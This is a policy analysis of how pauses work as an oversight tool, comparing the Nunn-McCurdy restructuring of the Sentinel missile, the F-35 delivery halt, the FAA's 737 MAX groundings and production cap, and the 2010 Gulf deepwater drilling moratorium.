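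If Congress does not receive the certification, the department may not commit money to the program's major contracts, according to a neighbouring section of the code on govinfo. The freeze ends only after Congress has had both the cost report and the certification for 30 days of continuous session, according to the code on CustomsMobile. Some programs can keep their milestone approval, chiefly those whose unit cost rose because fewer units were ordered for unrelated reasons, but the Secretary must still restructure them.

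### Termination as the default

Under Nunn-McCurdy, a program ends unless the Secretary signs a list of specific statements by a known date. Someone who wants the program to continue must persuade the Secretary to sign, and Congress can later hold the Secretary to those statements. An open-ended hold continues if nobody acts, so nobody has to defend the program.

However, the deadline covers only the decision to continue the program. The law sets no date by which the department must finish restructuring it or grant a new milestone approval, so this second stage can last for years.

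The short deadline also weakens the certification. In 60 days the Secretary can establish that the country needs a weapon, but engineers cannot redesign it and managers can hardly prove that a new structure controls costs, so those parts of the certification are closer to promises. The threat of termination is effective only if the department could do without the weapon.

### The Sentinel missile

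Sentinel is the Air Force's replacement for the Minuteman III, a nuclear missile that has been in service for about 50 years. The program includes a new missile, command centres and launch silos. It received Milestone B approval in September 2020, when the Air Force still hoped to reuse much of the Minuteman infrastructure.

In January 2024 the Air Force notified Congress of a critical breach in its Sentinel nuclear missile program. Defense One (2026) reported that the estimated cost had grown by 81%, largely because the old silos turned out to be unusable. The program had been on course to cost about $160 billion, according to Air Force Times' *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the department's estimate for a "reasonably modified" Sentinel as $141 billion. If the 81% refers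 to that version, the original estimate was about $78 billion.

William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, certified the Sentinel ICBM program in July 2024, almost six months after the notice to Congress. The law allows this because the 60-day deadline for certification runs from the due date of the cost report, not from the notice. LaPlante also withdrew the program's Milestone B approval and ordered a restructuring. The Air Force expected the restructuring to last into 2027, according to budget documents cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sentinel ICBM to Have First Launch in 2027*.

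#### What stopped and what continued

In February 2025 the Air Force told Northrop Grumman, the main contractor, to suspend design, testing and construction of the command and launch segment because the launch facility requirements were changing. Work on the missile continued. The company and the Air Force completed qualification tests of the first-stage motor in March 2025 and the second-stage motor in July, then assembled a complete three-stage missile for ground tests. The U.S. Air Force's *Delivering deterrence* also lists a finished design review for launch support equipment and construction of the first of three command centres. In October 2025 Northrop's chief executive said the company was continuing the program while it negotiated the new plan, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Northrop Checks Off Sentinel Milestones While Still Working on Program Restructure*.

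This scope made sense because the silos had caused most of the cost growth, and stopping the missile work as well would have put a skilled workforce at risk without solving the problem. However, GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, reports that several missile components had problems in ground tests that could lead to design changes and further cost growth.

Software work slowed without a stop order. The team decided to settle the software requirements first, so the amount of written code has hardly changed since late 2024, and only about 18% of the coding is complete. This is a reasonable way to use a pause if poor requirements were part of the problem, as officials say they were, but much of the program's riskiest work is still ahead.

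#### What the restructuring changed

The largest change was to the silos. In spring 2025 the Air Force decided to build 450 new ones instead of refurbishing the old. In February 2026 it was preparing to build a prototype silo in Utah so that engineers could test the design and construction methods before working in the missile fields. The Air Force at first expected to put most of the new silos on land it already owned, but in October 2026 it disclosed that up to 120, just over a quarter, might need newly acquired land, and it began a supplement to the environmental review it had completed in 2023. *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* (Hadley, 2026) describes the plans.

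The Air Force also reordered the flight tests. GAO's *National Security Snapshot* (2026), published in February, gave March 2028 as the date of the first flight, about four years later than originally estimated. That flight was to be a launch from a silo, which the Air Force has moved to the third quarter of fiscal 2030, about two years later. The Air Force now plans a first flight in 2027, but that missile and the next four will take off from a pad above ground. Launching from a pad may still be a good idea, since engineers will learn about the missile sooner, but the earlier date does not mean the whole system is ahead of schedule.

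In August 2025 the Secretary of Defense created a new post to manage Sentinel and other major Air Force programs, including the B-21 bomber. General Dale White holds the post and reports to the Deputy Secretary. The Air Force says the post will cut bureaucracy and speed up decisions. The post may well improve management, but it is not an independent check on the program. The bodies that do check the program, such as the cost assessment office and GAO, existed before the breach. GAO had recommended that the Air Force develop a plan for managing the risks of the transition from Minuteman to Sentinel, but the Air Force still had no such plan in February 2026.

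#### Where Sentinel stands in 2026

The department has kept control of Sentinel's budget and of the decision to restart full development, but it has had more difficulty estimating the cost. White told senators in April that the estimate would be complete by summer (Salem, 2026, *Sentinel cost estimate to be provided this summer*). Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* reported that the new figures were still not ready in September.

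The law required the cost assessment office to judge the new estimates reasonable before the July 2024 certification. Two years later, GAO wrote that it was unclear whether the preliminary estimates from that review were reliable. This is strong evidence that a 60-day deadline can lead officials to make a decision without a dependable basis.

Sentinel was close to receiving a new Milestone B approval on 5 December 2026 but did not yet have it, according to *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says* (Wolfe, 2026). The Air Force aims to have the first missiles in service in the early 2030s, compared with 2029 before the breach. Until Sentinel is complete, the Air Force must keep Minuteman III running, possibly until 2050, 14 years longer than planned. The old missiles will need spare parts and test flights throughout that time.

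### Refusing to accept unfinished F-35s

A buyer can also pause a program by refusing delivery. In July 2023 the Pentagon stopped accepting new F-35 fighters because the software for their computer upgrade, Technology Refresh 3, was not ready. Lockheed Martin kept building the aircraft and parked dozens of them at its plants.

A year later the Pentagon began accepting the jets with an interim version of the software, which was suitable for training but not for combat. It had originally required working software before it would accept the jets again, but it relaxed that condition because pilots couldn't train on parked jets. In place of the halt, it kept pressure on the contractor by holding back about $5 million per aircraft until the contractor delivered the missing capability.

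The missing capability has been slow to follow. According to GAO's July 2026 assessment, the StormBreaker, a guided bomb that several aircraft are to carry, reached initial capability on the Navy's F/A-18E/F in January 2026 and has since been used in combat. On the F-35 it is two years late, and officials say problems with the aircraft's software could delay it by another two. The bomb's managers now want to begin full-rate production without waiting for the F-35. Other problems may have contributed to the delay, but the F-35's software was still unfinished after the year without deliveries.

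The Air Force has instead kept accepting KC-46A tankers while fixing them. By January 2026 it had accepted 101 aircraft, although the remote vision system that guides refuelling still needed replacing and the redesign had just slipped by another year. The program office argues that this approach is the fastest and cheapest route to full capability. It gives crews aircraft to fly in the meantime, but each delivery adds to the number that will need a retrofit.

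After problems in early flight tests, the Army and Navy paused production of the hypersonic missile they share until it had flown successfully, a firmer condition than the F-35's. The Army completed an end-to-end test in the first quarter of fiscal 2025, using its own launcher for the first time, and GAO reports that it resolved the earlier quality problems. The pause created a production bottleneck, and the Army's first missile battery is more than two years late. Waiting for a test result was easier than with the F-35 because the missile had yet to enter service, while F-35 users were already counting on new aircraft.

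### Is certification automatic?

Critics say that the Nunn-McCurdy threat is empty. The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight objects in *Amend the Nunn McCurdy Act to Improve Congressional Oversight* (2025) that the Secretary of Defense can reinstate a program however large its overruns or delays. It also calls the law reactive, because Congress learns of a breach only after costs have risen. Sentinel had two advantages under the law: the Secretary judges whether the department's own weapon is essential, and a program with no rival easily meets the condition that no cheaper alternative exists.

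The Congressional Research Service counts 12 critical and 12 significant breaches in the ten years from 2012, but does not say how many of the critical ones ended in certification or cancellation. Certification does not guarantee success. OCX, a ground control system for GPS satellites, was certified after a critical breach in 2016. In late 2025 the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling it, after more than 13 years of development and $7 billion of spending, and the department had not decided by March 2026.

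Defense leaders cancel programs, but not necessarily through this procedure. The Army ended its M-10 Booker combat vehicle in 2025 as part of a wider reorganisation. That November, the Secretary of the Navy cut the Constellation class of frigates from 20 ships to two because the design was still unstable. The Navy plans to spend $2.0 billion to give the shipyard other work and to train and keep the shipyard's workers, so even a cancellation can include paying specialists to stay.

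Defenders of the law reply that its main effect comes before a breach, by giving managers a reason to act early. Some evidence supports this. In 2011 GAO described a "trip wire" process in which the Joint Staff examines rising costs so that a program can respond sooner. Breaches have also become less common since Congress strengthened the law in 2009 by adding the presumption of termination. They averaged about 5.7 a year in the 13 years from 1997 and 2.4 a year in the decade from 2012, a drop much too large to attribute to chance.

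The fall in breaches has other possible causes. Since 2018 the department has put many expensive programs on a faster route, the middle tier of acquisition, which the Nunn-McCurdy reporting rules do not cover. GAO's latest assessment includes 23 of them, worth at least $49 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2016) cites analysts who say managers can also take steps to avoid reporting a breach. Costs in general are still rising. In GAO's latest annual comparison, 46 of the 72 major programs with available data reported increases. The threat of a breach probably disciplines some programs, but the drop in breaches overstates its effect.

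It is harder still to tell whether restructuring slows later cost growth. The law requires a root-cause analysis after every critical breach, and RAND (2014) published a volume on the subject, but explaining past growth does not measure the effect of the remedy. One could compare programs just above the 25% threshold with those just below it, but if managers manipulate their figures to stay under the threshold, the two groups will differ from the start. Without such a comparison, one cannot credit restructuring when a certified program's costs level off, because the program may only have passed its most uncertain stage.

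Many breaches come after the decision to start production, when a program has fewer options for restructuring. GAO found in 2011 that nearly 40% came this late, and the share was more than half in the Congressional Research Service's figures for 2012 to 2021. By the production decision, the department has paid for the design and probably for factories, so redesigning or canceling the program is more expensive.

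The causes often go back much further. A 2017 RAND study, which the Congressional Research Service summarises, found that Air Force programs with extreme cost growth had typically received Milestone B approval too early. If so, withdrawing that approval is sensible, provided that the department does not grant the new one too early as well. Sentinel will soon show whether it can avoid this. In July 2026, five months before the planned approval, GAO reported that the Air Force was still designing the launch silo and launch control centre, and that only four of the program's 15 critical technologies were mature.

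## What did grounding the Boeing 737 MAX change?

The Department of Defense owns the weapons programs it pauses, so it can also decide when to restart them. In civil aviation, those roles are separate. Boeing designs and builds the 737 MAX, its best-selling airliner, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, decides whether it may fly. The FAA grounded the whole fleet for 20 months from March 2019, after two crashes, and grounded 171 of the MAX 9 version for under three weeks in January 2024, after a panel blew out in flight. The first grounding led Boeing to correct a dangerous design. The FAA accompanied the second with a limit on production, and almost three years later Boeing still needs the agency's agreement to build faster.

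### Two crashes and a 20-month halt

A Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets*. Both involved MCAS, flight-control software Boeing had added because the MAX's larger engines changed how the plane handled. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and pushed the nose down when that sensor indicated it was too high. In each crash, a false reading made MCAS do so repeatedly until the crew lost control.

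After the first crash, the FAA let the MAX keep flying and reminded pilots of an existing emergency procedure while Boeing rewrote the software. An internal FAA analysis from December 2018, which a House committee later made public, estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. After the second crash, China and many other countries grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March 2019.

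Boeing kept building the MAX during the grounding and had parked about 400 of them when it halted production in January 2020. It restarted production that May, six months before the FAA allowed the aircraft to fly again. Boeing therefore controlled its factory throughout, but it could not decide when the MAX would return to service. It had predicted a return in 2019, and it dismissed its chief executive that December as the grounding continued.

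### How Boeing's employees act for the FAA

An airliner needs several approvals. A type certificate approves the design, a production certificate approves the manufacturing system, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft is safe to operate. The FAA delegates part of the certification work to manufacturers.

*FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), by the Office of Inspector General of the FAA's parent department, the DOT, explains how the FAA delegates work to Boeing employees. Since 2009 the FAA has used a program called Organization Designation Authorization, partly to ease its own workload. Boeing employees known as unit members carry out inspections, issue airworthiness certificates and decide what to do about parts that depart from the approved design. Boeing pays them and must let them do this work without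 pressure from the rest of the company.

Delegation gives the FAA the help of people who know the aircraft well, which any regulator of a complicated technology, including AI, would want. It also makes the regulator dependent on what the company tells it. An earlier audit by the inspector general, from February 2021, found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process when they certified the MAX, but weaknesses in that process had still led to a serious misunderstanding of MCAS.

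### What the first grounding produced

The FAA lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020. Before an aircraft could carry passengers again, its airline had to install software that compared two sensors, activated MCAS only once for each high-nose event, and left the pilot enough control to override it. The airline also had to add a warning for when the sensors disagreed, reroute some wiring, test the sensors, and fly the aircraft once without passengers. Pilots needed new training, including time in a simulator.

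These restart conditions were good in that an inspector could check each one, but they all concerned the aircraft's design or how crews flew it. The only lasting change to factory oversight came during the grounding. On 26 November 2019, the FAA stopped letting Boeing's unit members issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX, so that FAA employees would inspect every new MAX.

The broader reforms came from Congress, which drew on accident investigations and an 18-month inquiry by a House committee. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act became law on 27 December 2020, more than five weeks after the FAA had lifted the grounding. It limited the FAA's power to delegate approval of critical design features, required manufacturers to disclose more about systems like MCAS, and required the FAA to protect unit members from interference. It also called for an expert panel on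 safety culture and for mandatory safety management systems, formal procedures for finding hazards and reducing risk before an accident.

| Change | Who required it | When it took effect |
|---|---|---|
| New MCAS software, wiring changes and pilot training | FAA, as conditions of flying again | From November 2020 |
| FAA employees issue every MAX airworthiness certificate | FAA, during the grounding | November 2019 to September 2025 |
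| Rules against pressure on unit members | Congress | FAA notice in September 2022, Boeing manual in June 2023 |
| Expert panel on safety culture | Congress | Report in February 2024 |
| Mandatory safety management systems for manufacturers | Congress | FAA rule in May 2024, with until May 2027 to comply |

Congress could have passed the law without a grounding, since the deaths and the investigations were reason enough. When the door-plug accident happened in January 2024, the panel had not yet reported and there was no rule on safety management systems. The FAA had lifted the grounding, and lost most of its bargaining power by doing so, years before these reforms reached the factory.

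The rules against pressure changed Boeing's behaviour. Boeing had taken almost six months on average to tell the FAA about an allegation that someone had interfered with a unit member. After updating its manual in June 2023, it reported allegations within seven days. But the inspector general found that the reports still lacked details the FAA needed, and that the FAA was slow to act on them. Of 34 allegations, the FAA had closed 14, after an average of 335 days. It had been reviewing the other 20 for more than 454 days on average.

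### The door plug and the second grounding

On 5 January 2024, an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 was climbing out of Portland, Oregon, when a door plug broke away. The plug is a panel that fills an opening some airlines use for an extra emergency exit. The cabin lost pressure and eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries, but the crew landed the plane safely.

Four bolts that should have held the door plug in place were missing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents, traced the error to Boeing's plant in Renton, Washington. According to the NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025), workers opened the plug on 18 September 2023 so that others could repair rivets nearby, and someone closed it the next day, when none of the technicians who specialised in door plugs was on duty.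 Nobody had filled in the form that records a removed part, so no quality inspector checked the work. The plug then moved upwards by fractions of an inch on each flight until it came free.

The FAA grounded about 171 MAX 9s with door plugs the day after the accident, while the more common MAX 8 kept flying. FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024) records how the conditions for returning them to service changed over the following days. The first order called for an inspection of four to eight hours per aircraft. On 8 January the FAA announced that it had approved an inspection method, but by the next day Boeing was revising the instructions in response to feedback. On 12 January the FAA added a trial of the inspection process on 40 aircraft and kept the rest grounded until it had studied the results.

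The FAA approved the final inspection procedure on 24 January. Mechanics had to examine both door plugs on each aircraft and their bolts, guide tracks and fittings. They also had to tighten the fasteners and repair any damage. Airlines began flying the MAX 9 again within days. Trying the inspection on 40 aircraft first was a sensible use of a short halt, because it tested the procedure before the airlines relied on it.

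The inspection could confirm that the plugs on these aircraft were secure, but not explain why a factory had delivered an aircraft without the bolts or stop the same factory from making a different mistake on the next one. The FAA dealt with the problems at the factory separately.

### The controls that outlasted the grounding

When the FAA released the aircraft, it also refused to let Boeing expand MAX production beyond 38 aircraft a month. *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow* (Catchpole and Shepardson, 2026) describes this limit as unprecedented. It did not force Boeing to slow down at first, because the company was building only about 30 a month, but Boeing had wanted to go faster for some time (Fortune, 2024).

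The FAA also spent six weeks auditing MAX production. It examined 89 aspects of the work at Renton, and Boeing failed 33 of them (37%), according to Fortune (2024). The FAA listed problems with the control of manufacturing processes, the handling and storage of parts, and the control of finished products. The auditors also recorded 23 cases in which employees did not follow procedures or lacked proficiency, according to a staff memo from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024). Boeing told its staff that it would work with those who had broken the rules to make sure they understood their instructions.

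In late February, FAA Administrator Mike Whitaker gave Boeing 90 days to write an improvement plan that addressed the findings of both the audit and the expert panel required by the 2020 law. Boeing delivered it on 30 May. According to the FAA (2024), Boeing promised clearer work instructions, more training, closer supervision of suppliers, more internal audits and a stronger system for employees to report safety problems. The FAA put more inspectors in the factories, and its senior officials met with Boeing every week to review performance data.

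FAA employees also continued to issue the airworthiness certificate for every new MAX, as they had since 2019. In August 2023, FAA officials had asked their superiors to hand this work back to Boeing. Their superiors had not yet approved the request when the plug blew out, and the accident prevented the handover.

In January 2024 the FAA said it would consider a more radical change, moving delegated work and the oversight of Boeing's quality system to independent third parties (FAA, 2024). It eventually let Boeing's own unit issue the certificates again instead.

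### Why a production cap gives a regulator lasting leverage

A regulator loses most of its leverage when a grounding ends, but the FAA could hardly have kept 171 aircraft out of service for a year while Boeing retrained its mechanics. The aircraft were safe to fly after an inspection, and the airlines that owned them had not caused the problem. A cap on production let the FAA release the aircraft and keep pressure on Boeing. In *Press Conference on Boeing’s Roadmap for Continuous Improvement*, FAA administrator Whitaker said the agency would approve no production increase "until we're satisfied".

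The regulator can also relax a cap one step at a time and see what happens. The factory keeps running, so inspectors can watch mechanics at work and compare defect counts from month to month. When a line stops, they can study paperwork and finished aircraft but cannot learn whether people follow the new procedures under schedule pressure. Keeping the line running also avoids the lost practice and restart hazards of a full halt.

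The FAA's power to fine Boeing was not a comparable threat. Fortune (2025) reports that the agency sought $3.1 million for alleged violations between September 2023 and February 2024. That is a small fraction of the price of one MAX, and far less than four extra aircraft a month are worth to Boeing.

But a cap limits production only if the company would otherwise exceed it. Boeing built well under 38 aircraft a month through much of 2024, when it also had a strike. In June 2025 its new chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said it had only recently returned to that rate, according to Michigan Public (2025). The FAA raised the limit to 42 in October. The cap can therefore have reduced the number of finished aircraft for only about four or five months, by up to 20 in total if Boeing could have gone straight to 42 a month. It probably affected planning earlier, because a manufacturer has to hire staff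 and order parts well before it raises production.

A company can also obey a production cap while building 38 bad aircraft a month, so the cap's value depends on how well the regulator judges quality before raising it. Whitaker's condition was much less specific than the list of repairs the FAA had demanded in 2020. That let the FAA respond to whatever it found, but it left Boeing and the public without a standard for judging the decision.

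### What auditors found at the FAA

Two investigations examined whether the FAA was able to make that judgement. The inspector general's audit, published in October 2024, found that the FAA carried out enough inspections but targeted them poorly. The FAA's own policy required at least 54 audits of Boeing and its suppliers over three years, and it had carried out more than 300. But inspectors chose what to look at based on their experience and what was happening on the factory floor that day. They rarely worked outside the first shift from Monday to Friday, although final assembly of the 737 and 787 involves more than 6,800 processes, some of which happen only at other times.

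Inspectors also treated related problems as separate. Between 2021 and 2023 they recorded 107 violations in inspection and testing at the 737 plant and classed three as systemic. They classed one violation as isolated even though it was a fault in work instructions that Boeing used on every aircraft. That classification meant Boeing did not have to look for the root cause. The FAA's database had no easy way to find repeat violations, so inspectors relied on memory.

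Most worryingly, the official who drafted the August 2023 request believed that quality was steadily improving, but when the inspector general's auditors analysed that official's own data on 737 inspections, they found the opposite trend. The average number of problems per aircraft had risen by 0.091 a month, or nearly three more problems per inspection over the 31 months from December 2020 to July 2023. Inspectors may have become more thorough, in which case the rise would exaggerate the decline in quality, but the data did not support the claim of improvement. The managers behind the request did not know that colleagues were still investigating allegations of pressure on Boeing's unit members. The FAA said it had criteria for returning the authority but could not produce any.

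The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) reached similar conclusions from a single accident. The board blamed Boeing for failing to give its workers adequate training, guidance and oversight, and named the FAA's ineffective enforcement and audit planning as a contributing cause. Boeing's instructions for removing parts had caused violations for at least ten years, and the FAA had accepted corrections that did not work.

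The NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* makes 11 recommendations to the FAA, one of which is to keep audit records for longer than five years and let inspectors use them. With only five years of records, the agency will struggle to recognise a problem that has lasted for ten. The board also asked for an independent review of Boeing's safety culture, even though the expert panel created by the 2020 law had reported on it only 16 months earlier.

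### Did the first reform miss the factory?

The obvious objection to the first grounding is that Boeing had 20 months to change and then delivered an aircraft with four bolts missing. The restart conditions dealt with MCAS, and most of the 2020 law with design approval and delegation. Neither did much about how Boeing assembled its aircraft.

The FAA had been warned about weak oversight of production before it grounded the MAX. The inspector general said in 2008 that manufacturers and the FAA were not supervising suppliers properly, and a joint FAA and Boeing review repeated the warning in 2014. In June 2020, during the grounding, the FAA asked Boeing to investigate gaps between sections of the fuselage on another airliner, the 787, and Boeing paused deliveries that year. The first pause lasted about two months, but the delays eventually totaled nearly two years.

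That second halt had the same weakness. Before mass production, a manufacturer is supposed to measure the first example of each part to show that its process can produce what the designers specified. The inspector general found that only one of the 787's seven fuselage sections had passed this check, and that it was also the only one with no reported manufacturing errors. Boeing repaired the aircraft it had already built and changed its processes, but did not repeat the check to show that the new processes worked. Rework has cost more than $5.8 billion.

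The one production control that came out of the MAX grounding failed to catch the missing bolts on the Alaska Airlines aircraft. Only FAA employees could issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2023, so the FAA certified the aircraft before its delivery that October. By then the cabin lining covered the door plug, and inspectors could not check its bolts. Without the removal form, nothing indicated that anyone had touched them.

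The FAA has largely accepted the criticism. Whitaker told Congress that the agency had been "too hands off" before the accident (Shepardson, 2024, *FAA not good at overseeing Boeing*). The agency agreed to all 16 of the inspector general's recommendations and told the NTSB that it had fundamentally changed how it oversees Boeing, according to CBS News. It pointed to the extra inspectors, the weekly reviews and the production cap.

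Boeing said that it regretted the accident and was continuing to strengthen safety and quality. Its finance chief had admitted in early 2024 that for years the company had put moving aircraft through the factory ahead of "getting it done right". Boeing also had a safety management system, which it had agreed to set up in a 2015 settlement with the FAA and had revised after the two crashes. But the system was voluntary, and the FAA had audited it only once, in June 2021. The NTSB concluded that in the two years before the blowout the system was inadequate and did not identify risks in advance.

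A better defence of the first reform is that it was meant to fix design approval and did. The FAA approved the smallest version, the MAX 7, only in August 2026, after almost a decade of review. It had carried out or directly reviewed important work on flight controls, crew alerts and Boeing's assumptions about pilots (FAA, 2026). In October it approved the largest version, the MAX 10, after what OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines* (2026) describes as extensive safety reviews and thousands of hours of test flights. The FAA had not looked at MCAS this closely before the crashes.

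Both arguments are sound. The first grounding led to stricter checks on new designs, and those checks were still working six years later. It therefore meets the test of lasting oversight for design, but not for production, which had not caused the crashes. The grounding may even have made production problems worse. The NTSB criticised Boeing for badly managing a decline in its workers' experience, and a production line that stops for months can lose workers. But the pandemic cut orders and jobs at the same time, so it is hard to know how much of the loss the halt caused.

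### Handing control back, 2025–2026

On 29 September 2025, the FAA began letting Boeing's unit members issue airworthiness certificates again for some MAX and 787 aircraft, in alternating weeks with FAA employees. The FAA (2025) argued that this would free its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly, where they could see whether mechanics were following the approved design. The missing bolts support that argument, because an FAA inspector had a much better chance of catching the mistake on the factory floor in September 2023 than at the final inspection.

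Alternating weeks also provided a comparison group, which few pauses in this field have had. In July 2026 the FAA (2026) announced that quality findings over eight months had been comparable in both sets of weeks, and it let Boeing resume issuing the certificates for all MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July. This is fairly good evidence that Boeing's staff were no more lenient than the FAA's. But the agency published no figures with the announcement, and Boeing knew in advance whose week it was. Similar results also cannot show that either group was finding hidden faults like the one in 2023.

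The inspector general had asked for specific, measurable criteria for returning this authority, and the FAA had promised them by 30 September 2025. It started the handover the day before. In its announcement, the FAA cited a thorough review of production quality but gave no threshold that Boeing had met. It plans to fix weaknesses in the database that tracks repeat violations by September 2027 and to finish training inspectors on the changes in March 2028. Unless that work is ahead of schedule, the FAA returned full authority to Boeing before repairing the tools it needs to notice if Boeing's problems return.

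The FAA has relaxed the production limit in steps over the same period.

| Date | MAX aircraft per month | What came first |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 38 | Cap imposed while Boeing was building about 30 |
| October 2025 | 42 | FAA safety inspectors reviewed the production lines |
| May 2026 | 47 | Boeing and the FAA completed a final "capstone" review |
| Second half of 2027 (Boeing's target) | 52 | Boeing needs its new line in Everett and steady work elsewhere |

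The first increase took almost 21 months. Boeing wanted it sooner, but Bryan Bedford, Whitaker's successor, said the agency was moving as fast as it reasonably could (AVweb's *FAA Holds Firm on Boeing 737 MAX Production Cap*). The next took seven months. Bedford described it as the FAA backing Boeing's decision and said the agency wanted to be "more collaborative" without softening its requirements (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*). Stephanie Pope, who heads Boeing's airliner business, told reporters that the company uses its own safety management system to judge when it is ready to speed up. Such systems are supposed to work this way, but it means the FAA is again relying on Boeing's assessment of itself.

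Boeing has not yet made full use of the latest increase. EconoTimes' *Boeing Delays Stable 737 Output at 47 a Month Into 2027* (2026) reports that Boeing needs until 2027 to prove it can sustain 47 a month. It delivered 367 of the jets in the first nine months of 2026, or about 41 a month, and expects to miss its target of 500 for the year. Boeing's own factories now limit output more than the FAA does. The delay is consistent with Ortberg's promise not to raise production without a stable system. It also reduces the FAA's leverage, as in 2024, because permission to build more is worth less to a company that cannot yet use it.

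Boeing kept the kind of control over the program that matters to its owners. It still sets the budget, staffing and schedule below the limit, and its company-wide order backlog reached a record $745 billion in September 2026. The FAA's remaining leverage is greatest at Everett, where Boeing has opened the first 737 assembly line outside Renton since 1970. The FAA has added the 737 to the Everett factory's production certificate, but *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reports that Boeing must still pass the final stages of an audit before it can deliver aircraft from the new line or increase production.

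## Can a regulator be rebuilt while the industry it oversees is stopped?

The FAA kept the same basic structure throughout the 737 MAX grounding. In 2010 the US Department of the Interior, which manages oil drilling in federal waters, tried to restructure a regulator during a halt. It stopped most deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico from late May to 12 October and began breaking up the agency that oversaw the drilling at about the same time. Interior wrote its main new safety rules before the halt ended, but it didn't open a separate safety bureau until almost a year after the halt. In July 2026 Interior merged that bureau back into a single offshore agency.

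### Why people distrusted the Minerals Management Service

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig at BP's Macondo well off Louisiana, killed 11 workers. The rig sank, and the well leaked oil for 87 days. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Department of the Interior, had approved the drilling.

Interior had created the MMS in 1982 to handle everything to do with offshore oil. It sold leases to companies, approved their plans, inspected their rigs and collected their royalties. Oil and gas leases brought Interior about $13 billion a year, one of the government's largest sources of income apart from taxes. A presidential commission concluded that the MMS's focus on revenue and energy development had weakened its safety rules and enforcement. Interior's inspector general had also reported that some MMS employees accepted gifts from oil companies.

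The agency seldom examined plans closely before approving them. GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2012) found that between 2000 and the explosion, the MMS approved 97% of exploration plans in the Gulf through "categorical exclusions". These exempt a project from a detailed environmental study because the agency has already judged that kind of activity harmless. Most plans received some extra analysis, but it relied on a mapping system with incomplete and inaccurate data.

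### How Interior split the agency

On 19 May 2010, nine days before he ordered the halt, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar signed an order to divide the MMS into three. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) would handle leasing, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) would handle safety, and the Office of Natural Resources Revenue would collect revenue. Norway had separated safety from resource management in 2004, and Interior's leaders had been considering a similar split before the explosion.

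Interior renamed the MMS the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement (BOEMRE) in June 2010. That October it moved revenue collection to a separate office. It did not separate leasing from safety until 1 October 2011.

| Function | Until June 2010 | Late 2010 to September 2011 | October 2011 to July 2026 | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leases, plans and environmental studies | MMS | BOEMRE | BOEM | Marine Minerals Administration |
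| Drilling permits, inspections and penalties | MMS | BOEMRE | BSEE | Marine Minerals Administration |
| Royalties | MMS | Revenue office | Revenue office | Revenue office |

The split took this long partly because the two jobs were hard to separate. A taskforce of more than 65 employees found 49 points at which BOEM and BSEE would depend on each other, and 16 of them needed new policies. Between September 2010 and February 2011, a consultant that Interior paid about $7 million delivered reports on how to organise the bureaus, so Interior was still deciding how to divide the agency when it let drilling resume.

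The regulator stayed busy while the rigs were stopped. Its staff were dealing with the largest marine oil spill in US history, writing rules, and reviewing permits for shallow water, where drilling could continue. Officials also told GAO that the split would not change the bureaus' work much at first.

### The halt in court

Salazar ordered the six-month halt on 28 May 2010, and two days later the MMS told companies that it covered new wells in more than 500 feet of water. The MMS stopped considering new permits, and operators had to suspend 33 wells they were already drilling. Existing wells kept producing oil.

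Hornbeck Offshore, which supplies vessels to drilling companies, sued on 7 June, and other companies joined. Judge Martin Feldman of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana blocked the order on 22 June. His opinion, *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar* (2010), held that the companies were likely to prove the halt arbitrary. Feldman found that Interior had not explained why it chose 500 feet when its own safety report discussed the risks beyond 1,000 feet, or shown that it considered alternatives, such as suspending individual rigs until they met the new requirements.

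Interior had also said that seven engineering experts peer-reviewed the safety report's recommendations. Five of them publicly disagreed with the blanket halt. The draft they reviewed had proposed a halt only for exploratory wells deeper than 1,000 feet.

Feldman's question, "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?", is a good test of a pause's scope. The FAA later grounded every 737 MAX because the planes shared a design with a known fault, but in June 2010 nobody knew exactly why the Macondo well had blown out.

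Salazar responded on 12 July with a second order, this one based on equipment instead of depth. It covered wells that used blowout preventers on the seabed or on floating rigs. These devices are designed to seal a well in an emergency. The Department of the Interior's *Decision memorandum regarding the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities* (2010) called the order a "temporary pause" meant to learn what had caused the accident, develop ways of containing a blowout, and make sure that companies could respond to another spill.

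The third reason justified a broad halt even if every other rig was well run. Oil companies planned to rely on the same cleanup equipment, and BP was already using it, so the Gulf would have had almost no defence against a second spill. BP had told the government in March that it could skim almost 492,000 barrels of oil a day. By early July, its skimmers were averaging the equivalent of less than 900 barrels a day.

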